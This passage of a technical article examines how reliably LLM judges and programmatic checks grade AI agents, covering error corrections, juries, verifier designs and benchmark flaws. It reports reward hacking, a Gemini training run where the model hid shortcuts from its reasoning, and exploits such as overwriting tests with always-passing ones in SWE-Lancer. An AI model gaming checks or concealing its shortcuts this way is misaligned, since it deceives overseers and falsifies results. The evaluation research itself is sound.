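The difficulty is that nobody knows a and b exactly. Developers estimate them from runs that people have labelled, and the correction divides any error by J. If a developer measured the lenient judge's false-pass rate as 0.55 instead of 0.60, the corrected success rate would come out at 32% instead of 20%. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

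[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

Here n is the number of judged runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right runs with human labels. Because the denominator is squared, the variance grows very quickly as a + b approaches 1. With 1,000 judged runs and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points for the strict judge and about 30 points for the lenient one.

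If the developer ignored the judge and used only human labels on 200 random runs, the margin would be less than 6 points. The correction can therefore be worse than having no judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens, and their result implies that a judge whose two error rates are equal must keep both below about 15% to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judged runs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

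### How a ranking can reverse

A judge that makes errors at the same rates for every agent still ranks them correctly, as long as a + b is less than 1 and there are enough runs. The ranking can reverse when the rates differ between agents. In this example, the judge is more lenient towards agent A:

| | True success rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
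| Agent A | 50% | 25% | 10% | 57.5% |
| Agent B | 54% | 10% | 10% | 53.2% |

Agent A is 4 points worse but looks about 4 points better. More runs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Self-preference, such as GPT-5's leniency towards its own failed code, can cause such a difference. The difference reverses a ranking only when the agents are close together, and most of the agents handling customer complaints were further apart.

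A judge that usually agrees with the correct labels can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 90% agreement for every model can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10. In the worst case, the judge's ranking of two models is reliable only if their scores differ by more than 20 points, and the best models are often much closer than that.

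They also describe an extreme case in which the ranking reverses completely. A judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model answers correctly wherever the judge does. Any correct answer to a question the judge got wrong then counts as an error, so the best model ranks last. This shows why a judge that is weaker than the models it grades can favor the worse models, not just score them imprecisely.

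Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two judges reversed the ranking of two models in real data. The judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with an answer key. By the answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better, but Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind and Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind. Self-preference can't explain this, because Gemma 4 marked down a model from its own family. Instead, both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma 3. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

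Correcting the scores made the comparison worse when Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, as a developer might do to reduce labelling. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a 64-point deficit to a 53-point lead. The shared correction also enlarged a small false difference on mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal.

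These were answers to exam questions, not agents' runs, and biology was the worse of the two subjects that Fiedler examined closely. But the biology result shows that a judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's, even with the same prompt and questions.

### Rare faults and long runs

Some developers use a judge to decide which runs a person should review. How useful its flags are depends on how common faults are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and the judge flags 85.7% of the faulty runs and 3.6% of the clean ones. It then flags about 43 faulty runs and 34 clean ones, so about 56% of its flags are correct.

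The two rates come from Mohammadi's step judge, with the false-fail rate set at the upper limit of its margin of error. The judge raised no false alarms in the test, and if that held generally, every flag would be correct. If one run in 20 were faulty, about 9% of the flags from the judge that read only the reply would be correct.

False alarms also accumulate when a judge grades each step and a single failed step fails the run. With a false-fail rate of f per step, a clean run of k steps gets at least one flag with probability

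1 − (1 − f)^k

if the errors are independent. A judge that wrongly flags only 2% of correct steps would flag 64% of clean 50-step runs. To keep that figure below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one correct step in a thousand.

Errors on neighbouring steps are probably not independent. A judge that misinterprets a rule may flag every step to which the rule applies, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. The 64% figure is therefore probably too high for a real judge with a 2% error rate. However, the same calculation explains why GPT-5 could grade most messages correctly in simulated customer-service conversations and still get every message right in fewer than half of the conversations.

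### Why juries help so little

One remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% if they all made the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from the other, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the correct answer. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation r between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

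effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For k = 9 judges and r = 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the number above 1 / r, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the sentences in the main set, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the two other sets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

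Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on a benchmark of preferences between answers.

The most accurate judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth 1.4 independent votes. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

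Adding weaker judges makes the errors more independent but doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the number of effective votes rose to 3.8, but the majority verdict was right less often than that of the three leading models.

Other tests also found little or no benefit from using several judges instead of one. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best three-judge jury of small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, and that judges who debated never beat their strongest member working alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared juries with single judges on seven sets of graded answers and found no clear advantage for juries on any of them. The jury of six in AgentJudgeBench also did no better than its best member.

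Juries are still useful against errors specific to one judge, such as GPT-5's leniency towards its own code. But a developer testing whether one system is better than another shouldn't count each vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant when they counted votes separately but not when they counted each question only once.

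### Correcting many grades with a few human labels

More judges can't replace human labels, but a few human labels can correct a large number of grades. The method is called prediction-powered inference. A judge grades all the runs, people label a random sample of them, and the developer adds the average difference on that sample to the judge's pass rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all runs + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled runs

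Suppose the lenient judge passes 66% of 10,000 runs. People label 200 of the 10,000 and pass 42 (21%), while the judge passes 130 of the same 200 (65%). The estimated pass rate is 66 + 21 − 65 = 22%, close to the true 20%. The method doesn't require the judge to be accurate or to make the same errors on every agent, because people label a sample of each agent's runs.

A bad judge saves little human labeling, though it doesn't bias the result. Dorner and colleagues show that with unlimited judged runs, the best possible use of the judge makes each human label as useful as 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without it, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. At best, the strict judge would make 200 labels as useful as about 320, and the lenient judge would make them as useful as about 210.

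They also prove that if the judge agrees with the correct verdicts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the judge errs on 10% of both right and wrong answers, 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of about 330 labels alone. In tests on exam questions and chat answers, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

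The limit applies when the judge and the model it grades have comparable ability, as is usual when a developer tests a new model. It also applies to cheap human graders, whom Dorner and colleagues treat as another imperfect judge. It doesn't apply when checking the work is much easier than doing it, as may be the case when a judge only has to find a saved file in a screenshot.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, a version of this method was the only one that put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and its margin of error excluded the true lead of 4.8. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports more encouraging results on four sets of real judge data, where tests corrected this way found nonexistent differences no more often than they should.

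The two corrections fail in different circumstances. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels when the agent changes, because the judge's average error changes with the agent's success rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it stays valid when the success rate changes, provided that a and b stay the same. Fiedler's results show that this condition is risky to assume when the runs come from different models. A developer who compares several agents therefore needs some labels for each.

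### Judges' grades as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If a judge's errors were random, they would mainly slow training, because right work would still receive a higher average reward than wrong work, by 1 − a − b.

But judges' errors are rarely random. The strict judge passes 69% of right work and 8% of wrong work. Suppose it passes one kind of false claim 80% of the time. The model then gets more reward on average for making that claim than for doing the task properly, so training will favour the claim. As the model makes the claim more often, the false-pass rate rises above the 8% measured before training. This is plausible, because Mohammadi's step judge passed most of the replies with invented promises. Correcting the average score can't fix the problem, because training rewards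 individual runs.

This concern, known as reward hacking, was one reason the Chinese company DeepSeek gave in January 2025 for not training its reasoning model R1 with step-level reward models. DeepSeek also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step was correct, and it thought repeatedly retraining the reward model would take too many resources. For mathematics and code, it trained R1 using rules that checked the final answer.

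A more recent case shows that grading the process can hide a fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

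This happened by accident in one training run, not in a controlled experiment, but it matters for any judge that reads an agent's thoughts. After such training, the record would look cleaner without a matching improvement in behaviour. Tool calls and their results are safer to grade because the agent can't leave them out of the record the way it can leave out a thought.

Training with a judge can nevertheless work. In *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to search for tools and call them in a simulated environment. The researchers combined three rewards:

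- The format reward checks that each step contains the required parts, such as a plan.
- The plan reward checks the agent's plan against a map of which tools depend on which others, and then checks whether the agent's calls follow the plan.
- The outcome reward combines the share of the expected tools that the agent found and used with a score for the final answer, which comes from a judge model or from rules.

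A judge thus grades answers here, while programs grade the steps. The researchers also multiplied the plan reward by the final answer's score, so a tidy plan earned nothing if the answer was wrong. They call this multiplication a gate. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two benchmarks after training with different rewards.

| Rewards | ToolBench (765 tasks) | API-Bank (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
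| All three, with the gate | 49.7% | 24% |
| All three, without the gate | 40.6% | 20% |
| No plan reward | 44.6% | 18% |
| No format reward | 44.2% | 14% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 31.9% of the ToolBench tasks, so the combined rewards helped considerably. Removing the gate lowered the score by 9 points. Yue and colleagues explain that an internally consistent plan can still omit a tool that the task requires, and without the gate the agent earns the reward for such a plan. On ToolBench, the ungated plan reward did worse than no plan reward, although that 4-point gap could be chance. The differences on API-Bank amount to only a few tasks.

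The experiment supports rewarding steps as well as outcomes, provided step rewards count only when the outcome is right. Judges' errors can still affect the training. Four language models voted on the map of tool dependencies, so any mistakes they share carry over to the program that checks the plans. Step rewards also depend on the final answer's score, and where a judge gives that score, a false pass rewards both the wrong answer and the plan that led to it.

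## Judges designed to make fewer errors

Several of the errors described so far come from the judge's design. Mohammadi's reply-only judge had no access to the steps, and the judges in AgentJudgeBench had instructions to give full marks by default. A defender of judges can therefore reply that premises 2 and 3 hold for poor designs, and that a better design would remove much of the problem. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, a judge for web agents, is a detailed attempt at a better design.

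### How the Universal Verifier grades a run

Rosset and colleagues wrote about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts for the verifier. In one of their examples, an agent has to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier grades the run in six stages:

1. A model that sees only the task writes the criteria and assigns points to each. Here there are three: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the last step before the order becomes binding.
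2. A model scores the criteria from the agent's written actions alone.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant few per criterion.
4. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots and scores the criteria again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts. In this run the agent lost a point for writing "Cardon" as "Caron".
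5. A separate pass looks for lasting changes that the user didn't request.
6. A final call decides the outcome, which is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

This takes many calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

Most of these stages fix a fault in an earlier version. When a single call both wrote and scored the criteria, they tended to be lenient ones that the agent had already met. Other early criteria required things the user hadn't asked for. For example, one task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The early criteria also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so a successful run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. After those three criteria were removed and the one for searching Spotify was reworded, the run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

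The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that apply. One user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight on certain dates, and asks the agent to say so if there is no such flight. The agent earns 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights exist, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its score is 10/13, or 77%, just under the 80% that Rosset and colleagues require for a process success. If there were no direct flights, the third criterion would not apply, and the same work would score 9/9.

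The verifier also tries to penalise each mistake only once. An agent was asked for the net worth of the member with the longest surname across two boy bands, and wrongly picked Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. The agent lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome still counted as a failure because the answer was wrong.

Process and outcome scores can also differ when something outside the agent's control blocks the task, such as a login wall or a sold-out product. An agent that reports the obstacle clearly gets full credit for process but fails on outcome, because the user didn't get what they wanted. An agent that gives up after one attempt loses process points. To apply this rule, the verifier has to decide what the agent could have done, and judges in OSWorld-Pro did far worse than people on that kind of question.

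The pass for side effects is separate because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do unasked. One agent, asked only to compare shipping times for a coolant sensor, also put the sensor in the shopping cart. An agent that causes a side effect like this usually fails on outcome but loses only some of the process points.

### Few false passes, many false fails

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges on two sets of human-labelled runs from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions. WebJudge reads the actions and a few relevant screenshots but not the final answer. The table compares their outcome verdicts with people's, first using each judge's original model and then using GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier.

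| Judge and model | False passes, 140 runs | False fails, 140 runs | Kappa, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False fails, 106 runs | Kappa, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
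| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The verifier has the fewest false passes and the highest kappa on both sets, but it rejects almost a third of successful runs. Like the newer judges tested on AgentRewardBench, it is therefore better suited to picking out successful runs than to measuring how often an agent succeeds.

The verifier's kappa for process is 0.59 on the first set and 0.43 on the second, lower than for outcomes on both sets. People also agree with each other less about process than about outcomes, so part of the difference comes from the question itself.

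Both tests probably overstate the verifier's accuracy. The designers used the 140 runs to develop it, trying 32 versions over three weeks and checking each against the human labels. Kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across trials even with identical prompts, so a version could look like an improvement by chance. The 1% false-pass rate is also uncertain, because the published rates imply that only about 59 of the 140 runs were failures. Even with no false passes among 59 failures, the true rate could plausibly be 5%.

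The 106 runs were new to the verifier, but their labels weren't independent of it. Annotators first judged each run without help, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. The table uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39 and it rejected 62% of successes. The published rates imply that it passed 15 runs, and that annotators counted 11 of those as successes in both rounds. Of the runs it rejected, annotators counted 18 as successes at first, but only 6 after reading its reasoning.

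Some of these changes corrected real mistakes. One annotator had marked a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions as successful because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the filtered results. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and only new labels from people who never saw the verdicts could distinguish corrections from deference. The revised labels also favour the verifier in the comparison with WebVoyager and WebJudge, because the annotators saw only the verifier's reasoning.

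### How much is due to the newer model

The verifier's advantage in overall agreement comes from its design, as Rosset and colleagues conclude. The older judges improved only modestly with GPT-5.2, and WebJudge's kappa fell on the first set. But the conclusion doesn't hold for false passes, where changing the model made more difference than changing the design. With GPT-4o on the 140 runs, the verifier passed 36% of failures and WebVoyager passed 45%. Switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 lowered its rate to 10%.

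The design mainly helps a strict judge reject fewer successes. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager rejected 44% of successes and the Universal Verifier rejected 32%, even though the verifier also passed fewer failures. With GPT-4o, the rates were 24% and 12%. A developer who runs the design on a weak model should still expect it to pass many failures.

The choice of judge strongly affects published scores. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6% and GPT-5 90.6%. The Universal Verifier gave them 37.9% and 71.0%. The gap between the two agents grew from 16 to 33 points, as one would expect if the original judge's leniency had narrowed it.

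The new scores also differ from the true success rates. A judge that rejects 32% of successes and passes 1% of failures would give even a perfect agent a success rate of only 68%, yet the verifier gave GPT-5 71%. The verifier therefore probably rejects a smaller share of GPT-5's successes than of Fara-7B's, but Rosset and colleagues measured its error rates only on Fara-7B.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

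The Universal Verifier makes better use of the record but can't check anything outside it. A judge with tools can, by opening a file, querying a database or visiting a web page. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *AJ-Bench* on 516 runs from 155 tasks. For tasks on files, databases and office software, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state and let the judge explore it. For web research, the judge could browse. In one example, an agent gave the wrong release date for a technical report. A judge without tools said it couldn't confirm the date, while a judge with a browser opened the report's page and found the correct date.

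Giving the judges tools raised average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores without tools are very low. About half of the file, database and office runs had succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would get an F1 of 62 to 67 on each group of tasks. GPT-5 mini scored below that baseline on four of the five groups without tools, and above it on all five with tools.

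A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini with them, although Shi and colleagues write that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best judges without tools. Tools can also lower a judge's score, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from about 70 to 63 on the file tasks when it could inspect the files.

The error rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 show where the gain comes from.

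| Tasks | False passes without tools | False passes with tools | False fails without tools | False fails with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Text documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |
| Web research, deep | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Web research, wide | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |

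With tools, DeepSeek rejected correct work less often in every group, presumably because it could confirm things it had previously treated as doubtful. But it still passed about half of the failed file runs, and on deep research it passed more wrong answers than it did without them. This pattern is the opposite of the Universal Verifier's and would be a poor basis for choosing training examples.

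Missing evidence explains few of the remaining errors. On the file tasks, Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of DeepSeek's errors to misreading what a tool returned and 37% to drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. Only about 7% came from skipping a necessary tool call or choosing the wrong tool. In one case, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder, but it left one copy of each file behind. The judge noticed this, considered whether every copy should have moved, and decided that the agent's reading was defensible. The checking program required every copy to move. The instruction is somewhat ambiguous, so some of these errors may be disagreements about what the task required.

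Other errors come from a lack of expertise. In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network's code and changed the wrong line. The judge read the whole file and followed the agent's change through it, but never checked the layer that contained the bug. Access to the code didn't help the judge because it couldn't find the bug on its own.

The correct labels for the file and database tasks came from checking programs, with a manual review. Where such a program exists, a judge with tools is expensive and less accurate than the program. These judges are more useful for tasks such as open-ended research, where nobody can write the check in advance.

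### Specific criteria and near-human agreement

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 report much higher agreement between judges and people. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 tasks built from "skills", written procedures that agents can load for jobs such as checking citations. Its judge, GPT-5.5, reads the run and inspects the final files, then marks each criterion as met or not met. Some criteria concern the result and others the process. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on 130 vague requests, such as booking "my usual restaurant", where the agent has to infer some details from the user's history and ask for others. Claude Sonnet 5 judges whether the booking has the right restaurant, time and party size.

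The table compares these results with those of two judges that answer broader questions. One is the Universal Verifier on its second set. The other is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that act on images. This judge passes a run only if the run meets five general criteria, such as completing the task and causing no side effects.

| Judge | What it decides | Sample | Agreement with people | Kappa |
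|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether a reasonable user would be satisfied | 106 runs | 88% | 0.58 |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether the run meets five general criteria | 100 runs | 86% | 0.71 |
| Ning and colleagues | Whether the run meets every specific criterion | 100 runs | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Ning and colleagues | Whether it meets one specific criterion | Criteria from the same 100 runs | 95.7% | 0.89 |
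| Li and colleagues | Whether it meets one specific criterion | 941 decisions on 50 tasks | 96% | 0.90 to 0.91 |

Like the Universal Verifier, the judge in Ma and colleagues' paper errs mostly by rejecting successful runs. It passed only 2 of 56 failed runs, but the reported figures imply that it rejected 12 of 44 successful ones.

The tasks in the two autumn benchmarks are easier to judge. In iPrefBench, the judge receives the user's true profile and the intended answers, so if the user wanted a table for three at 7:30, it only has to compare the booking with that request. The instructions also tell it to follow each criterion's literal wording, even when the request seems to demand more or less. In SkillForgeBench, two experts split compound criteria and gave each part an explicit condition for passing, which settled many disputes before the judge saw a run. The judges in these two benchmarks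 are also newer models than the other two judges, and none of the studies separates the effect of the model from that of the criteria. But an even newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still did badly in OSWorld-Pro when asked whether a subgoal was feasible, so a strong model alone doesn't produce this level of agreement.

High agreement on criteria also doesn't show that the criteria are right. If a person and a judge had both applied the old list for the Nashville concert, they would have agreed that the ticket information was missing, and both would have failed a good run. Li and colleagues tested for this to some extent by having two experts rate a sample of 1,611 criteria for qualities such as relevance and coverage of the procedure. The average ratings were about 4.5 out of 5.

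The validation samples are large enough to support the overall figures. Li and colleagues put the judge's disagreement with people between about 2% and 5%, allowing for the decisions coming from only 50 tasks. Ning and colleagues found 3 disagreements in 100 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between roughly 1% and 9%. However, only one person labelled each of those runs, so some of the disagreements may be the labeller's mistakes.

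The samples provide less evidence about how the judges treat different agents. All 941 decisions in SkillForgeBench concern runs by Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the eight agents tested, and the judge may do worse on weaker agents. Ning and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each agent.

The SkillForgeBench result also depends on the judge model. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same runs with the same criteria. The table shows the share of the 50 tasks on which each agent met every criterion for the result when it had access to the skill.

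| Agent | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20% | 8% |

Opus scored 54% by the human labels, so GPT-5.5 was close and Sonnet 5.5 was far too strict. The judges differed much less on single criteria. Opus met 82% of them according to GPT-5.5 and 78% according to Sonnet 5.5. The gap is wider for whole tasks because one unmet criterion fails the task. Opus's lead over GLM-5.2 also shrank from ten points to two, which amounts to a single task. The agents' ranking stayed the same, which is why Li and colleagues call the criteria robust. A developer who switches judge models still needs to validate the new one, even if the criteria stay the same.

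## Checking outcomes by program

Switching judge models can change an agent's score sharply, as it did in SkillForgeBench. When a program checks the outcome, the score doesn't depend on the choice of judge model. The fourth premise of the argument for verifiable outcomes is that programs also make fewer errors.

### What the program inspects

Four kinds of check are common. The descriptions of OSWorld and AssistantBench come from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

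| Kind of check | Example | What the program inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Database state | τ-bench | Whether the final database equals the expected one, and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts |
| Machine and file state | OSWorld | Files, settings and applications on a virtual computer after the run, with a separate script for each task |
| Unit tests | SWE-bench | Whether the changed code behaves as the tests require |
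| Answer matching | AssistantBench | Whether the agent's answer matches a reference answer |

SWE-bench checks an agent's patch with two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and is used to check that the patch didn't break anything else. The patch must pass both sets, and the agent doesn't see either of them.

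A state check can be very simple. Each OSWorld task starts from a saved copy of a desktop computer, and a script inspects the final state, as Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, describe. In one task, the agent has to find a photo of Mount Hua, a mountain in China, and rename the file after the mountain. A check for this could work as follows:

1. Restore the saved copy, so that every agent starts with the same files.
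2. Give the agent the request and wait until it stops.
3. Look up the photo's new name.
4. Compare it with a list of accepted names, such as "Mount Hua.jpg", "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Hua.jpg".
5. Pass the run if the name is on the list, and otherwise fail it.

The program receives a file name without any information about who chose it, so it can't favour an author or a writing style, and it always gives the same verdict on the same name. But that verdict can still be wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", a reasonable name that wasn't on the list. The program failed that run, and it would fail any other agent that chose the same name.

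A program's check is repeatable only if its environment stays the same. Some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail merely because the operating system or Python version was different, and a check that reads a live website can give a different result when the website changes.

### Correct work that programs reject

Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had produced a valid solution. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, so the failure was uninformative about the agent.

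| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid solutions | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| **All** | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's answer matching rejected correct answers, including a list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where one agent got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. In OSWorld, one task was to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data.

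WorkArena, which checks records and fields in business software, had no wrong verdicts. With only 24 runs, its actual error rate could be as high as 14%, and WebArena's could be between 10% and 42%.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it gives no evidence of how common false passes are. It also doesn't give the false fail rate, because that depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures are really successes and there are no false passes. If the agent passes 60 of 100 runs, the check has wrongly failed about 4 of 64 successes, or 7%. If it passes only 10 of 100, the check has wrongly failed about 10 of 20, or half.

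The audit itself relied partly on judges. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The four raters' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts in those 104 runs ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

Cui and colleagues examined both passes and failures on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. They reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no false passes. Two annotators then reviewed the failures of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One found 37 valid solutions and the other 35, with 34 in common. The false fails had three main causes:

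- The script accepted only one way of doing the task. One agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of the menus, and failed.
- The list of accepted results was incomplete, as with the photo of Mount Hua.
- The request was ambiguous. One agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It used column D, but the script looked only at column C.

The scripts gave this agent a success rate of 55.9% on 361 tasks. Counting the 34 agreed cases as successes raises the rate to about 65%, which means the scripts rejected about 14% of the agent's successful runs. The published results imply that the scripts rejected between 20% and 27% of the successes of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. So a program can understate one agent's ability more than another's even if it has no information about which agent it is grading.

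Cui and colleagues also built a judge that can reread screenshots, run commands and operate the desktop. On the Claude agent's runs, it agreed with the human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with about 90.6% for the scripts, which made 34 errors. This directly challenges the fourth premise, although the researchers had an interest in the result because relabelling the scripts' false fails raised their judge's precision from 79.2% to 94.0%. The scripts would still be safer for selecting training examples, because they passed none of the failed runs, while the judge passed about 12%.

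### An agent that does nothing

Other programs do pass wrong work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty replies. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks that the first agent passed, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. Comparing databases can't distinguish an agent that looked up the rules and refused from one that did nothing.

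The 38% is a baseline, like the score a judge would get by approving everything, so a score of 35% on these tasks is no evidence of skill. It is not a false pass rate for real agents, because they usually take some action.

Zhu and colleagues used this example to argue for the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers how to design tasks, check outcomes and report results. It has three rules for comparing states. The accepted states should include every state that a successful agent could reach, which prevents false fails. The program should also inspect things the agent had no reason to change, such as unrelated files. The required state should be complex enough that a trivial action can't produce it. This last rule may explain why the two audits differ, since an agent is unlikely to rename the right photo by accident.

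A review of ten agent benchmarks found flaws in how seven of them checked outcomes. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, checked a database log for the command "SLEEP" as proof of one type of attack. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any work.

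### Tests that are too weak and too strict

SWE-bench's tests have had more scrutiny than any other check described here, and they pass some incorrect fixes and fail some correct ones. Most of them were written to confirm one particular fix, not to separate all correct fixes from all incorrect ones.

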